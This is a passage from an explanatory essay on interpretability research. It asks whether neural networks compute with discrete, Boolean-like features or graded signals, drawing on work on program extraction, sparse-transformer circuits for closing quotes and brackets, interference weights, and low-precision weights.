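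In the network for binary addition, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The extracted program is the standard adder, in which the output bit is the XOR of the two input bits and the carry, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. Primozic's network used waves for the same task, but it received all the bits at once, whereas this network received one column at a time and had to store only a carry. How inputs are presented may therefore affect which mechanism a network learns.

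The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The table shows some groups of similar tasks.

| Task | Programs extracted | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise AND, OR, XOR and NOT | 4 of 4 | – |
| Sum of all numbers so far, or of the last 2 to 7 | 7 of 7 | – |
| Repeating the current number or an earlier one | 6 of 6 | – |
| Adding numbers in base 2 to base 7 | 1 of 6 | Every base except 2 |
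| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 | Every modulus except 3 |
| Smallest or largest number so far | 0 of 2 | Both |
| Most frequent number so far | 0 of 3 | All |

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Some networks had nearly discrete hidden states, but noise or nonlinearity caused the method to assign a few of them the wrong number. Others, including those that tracked the most frequent number, stored a continuous quantity. The failures with remainders might have another cause. A network that keeps its running total as an angle would have hidden states on a circle, which the method does not test for.

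Many of the successes aren't Boolean either. Thirteen of the 32 programs only store or add numbers. The program that sums the last five numbers keeps five values and adds them. Those values are whole numbers only because the inputs were, and the program would work equally well on fractions.

### A circuit followed step by step

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained transformers at OpenAI to be easier to interpret. They trained the models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For simple tasks, the smallest circuits that worked were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

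One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, describes the circuit in four steps:

1. The opening mark activates one of two channels in the residual stream, one for single quotes and one for double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. The first neuron is positive for either kind of quote. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
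3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the text in between, and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token.
4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It still worked when Gao and colleagues fixed all the model's other nodes at their average values, and the model failed at the task when they disabled the circuit.

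The first neuron computes "single OR double". The second subtracts one signal from the other, but because only one kind of quote opens the text, its output is effectively a single bit. The attention head copies that value as a real number, like an analog switch. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark gets the higher score, and its size affects how much probability the model assigns to that mark. A Boolean formula therefore predicts the model's choice, although none of the four steps rounds a signal.

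A second circuit, for closing lists, relies on graded values. Python marks a list with square brackets, and a list inside another needs two closing brackets at the end. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so the average indicates how deeply the lists are nested. A second head signals "nested" only when this average exceeds a threshold. An engineer would probably call this an analog averager followed by a comparator.

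Averaging can make the model misjudge nesting in long lists. Suppose an open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model would treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model did make it on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched open brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake, where the model treated a flat list as nested. This is strong evidence for a mixed-signal mechanism, because the researchers located the threshold before they looked for the errors.

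### Rounding every node in a circuit

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were Boolean. They inserted a step function at every node, so that each could take only two values, and sharpened the steps gradually during training. They could often do this without ruining the circuit, though the results were noisy. Rounding tended to do less damage to models with more total weights but the same number of nonzero ones. It also tended to do less damage to models with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger, so a smaller circuit is not necessarily more Boolean.

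Some nodes seemed impossible to reduce to two values. One node in the bracket circuit is discrete but has three values, for text outside any list, inside one list and inside two. Other nodes are graded quantities that grow steadily through the text so that attention favours recent tokens.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Their training may also favour tidy mechanisms, so Gao and colleagues tested whether an ordinary model has similar ones. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translated between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output a single quote. The ordinary model evidently represents the kind of quote in a way that corresponds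 to the sparse model's signal, but this doesn't establish whether the signal functions as a bit there.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. Superposition is one reason ordinary models are much harder to interpret weight by weight. Even if a researcher knew every feature, the connections between features would still interfere.

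Two features can connect through the residual stream if one writes to it and the other reads from it. The strength of the connection, called a virtual weight, depends on how much the direction written overlaps with the direction read. In the earlier example of five features spaced evenly around a circle, if the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, only 5 of the 25 virtual weights are useful, the ones from each feature to itself. The other 20 are nonzero because five directions share two dimensions.

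Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted connections interference weights. They trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, which has 10,000 virtual weights but needs only 100. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the needed weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so a size cutoff could not separate them.

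*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an example in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

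The model still gets the right answer because other signals outweigh the bad one. Three paths contribute to each token's score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, so it has the highest total. Rounding each path to its top choice would leave only three wrong tokens, so the right answer depends on adding graded scores. The modular-addition networks combine their frequencies in much the same way.

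### Why the weights are not a wiring diagram

Nearly every pair of features in this model has some connection, unlike the parts on a circuit board, which are either wired together or not. The size of a connection is a poor guide to whether it matters. The "utions" connection was the largest of its kind, but its effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN". Other large weights were useful. For instance, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

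A researcher therefore has to run the model on a lot of text to learn which connections matter. Adler and colleagues could read gates from the signs of the weights in small networks where each input had its own wire. Interference weights also have signs, so in a language model the same method could find gates that the model doesn't use.

Removing the connections with the least effect helps only partly. The model's 2.9 million weights become about 331 million when written out as virtual weights. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70 per cent, performance worsened by 0.01 nats, and when they removed 85 per cent, it worsened by 0.07. Removing 85 per cent still leaves about 50 million connections in a model with one layer. The connections' effects varied continuously over ten orders of magnitude, so there was no clear boundary between used and unused connections. Turner and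 colleagues think a different choice of features might give a much shorter list.

### Low-precision weights

Engineers often store a language model's weights with as few as four bits each, which allows only 16 values, and the model still works well. This doesn't show that the model is digital, because a weight only sets how much of a signal a neuron passes on, and the signal itself can still be graded. For example, a neuron whose weights are limited to 1 and −1 can output 0.42 when its inputs are 0.83 and 0.41.

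Rounding errors in the weights also tend to cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, using weights that average 0.5 and are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Each rounding error is typically about 0.03. If the errors are independent, they add up to about 0.9 in a total of 500, or 0.2 per cent. The network can work with coarse weights because it adds up many of them, which doesn't require logic gates.

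Some of the networks already described combine very simple weights with graded signals. The extracted program for the sum of the last five numbers multiplies only by 0 or 1, but the totals it carries can be any size. Newgas's networks used only two weight values and passed on signals of intermediate strength. So a researcher testing for Boolean features has to round the activations.

### How precise an explanation has to be

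Nearly every experiment that rounded a model's signals or removed its connections made the model perform worse, so whether neural networks count as digital depends on how much loss is acceptable. Vaintrob's *Dmitry's Koan*, a forum post, argues that researchers can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". At the coarsest scale, statistics about which words follow the previous two or three account for most of what a large language model gains over random guessing, but nobody would call them an explanation of the model. At the finest scale, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training, including each memorised sentence.

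The codebook results show how a single percentage can make the effect of rounding look misleadingly small. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, and the 410-million-weight model reduced this to 2.41. With eight codes per attention head, its loss was 2.74, so the rounded model kept 96 per cent of the improvement. The 160-million-weight model also achieved 96 per cent of the larger model's improvement, so rounding raised the loss about as much as switching to a model with 250 million fewer weights.

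Vaintrob suggests comparing explanations with deliberately worsened copies of the same model. A sampling procedure would make these copies by choosing random weights close to the trained ones that give a chosen, higher loss. He expects this to remove memorised details first and keep the more general mechanisms. Researchers could then compare a model with binary features to a worsened copy with the same loss. If both made similar mistakes, rounding would have removed mostly minor detail. If the binary model failed at tasks the worsened copy could still do, those tasks would probably depend on the strengths of features.

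The precision needed also depends on what the explanation is for. In the bracket-counting circuit, the rule "two open brackets, so close two" is accurate for short lists, but a researcher needs the average and its threshold to predict when the model will fail on long lists.
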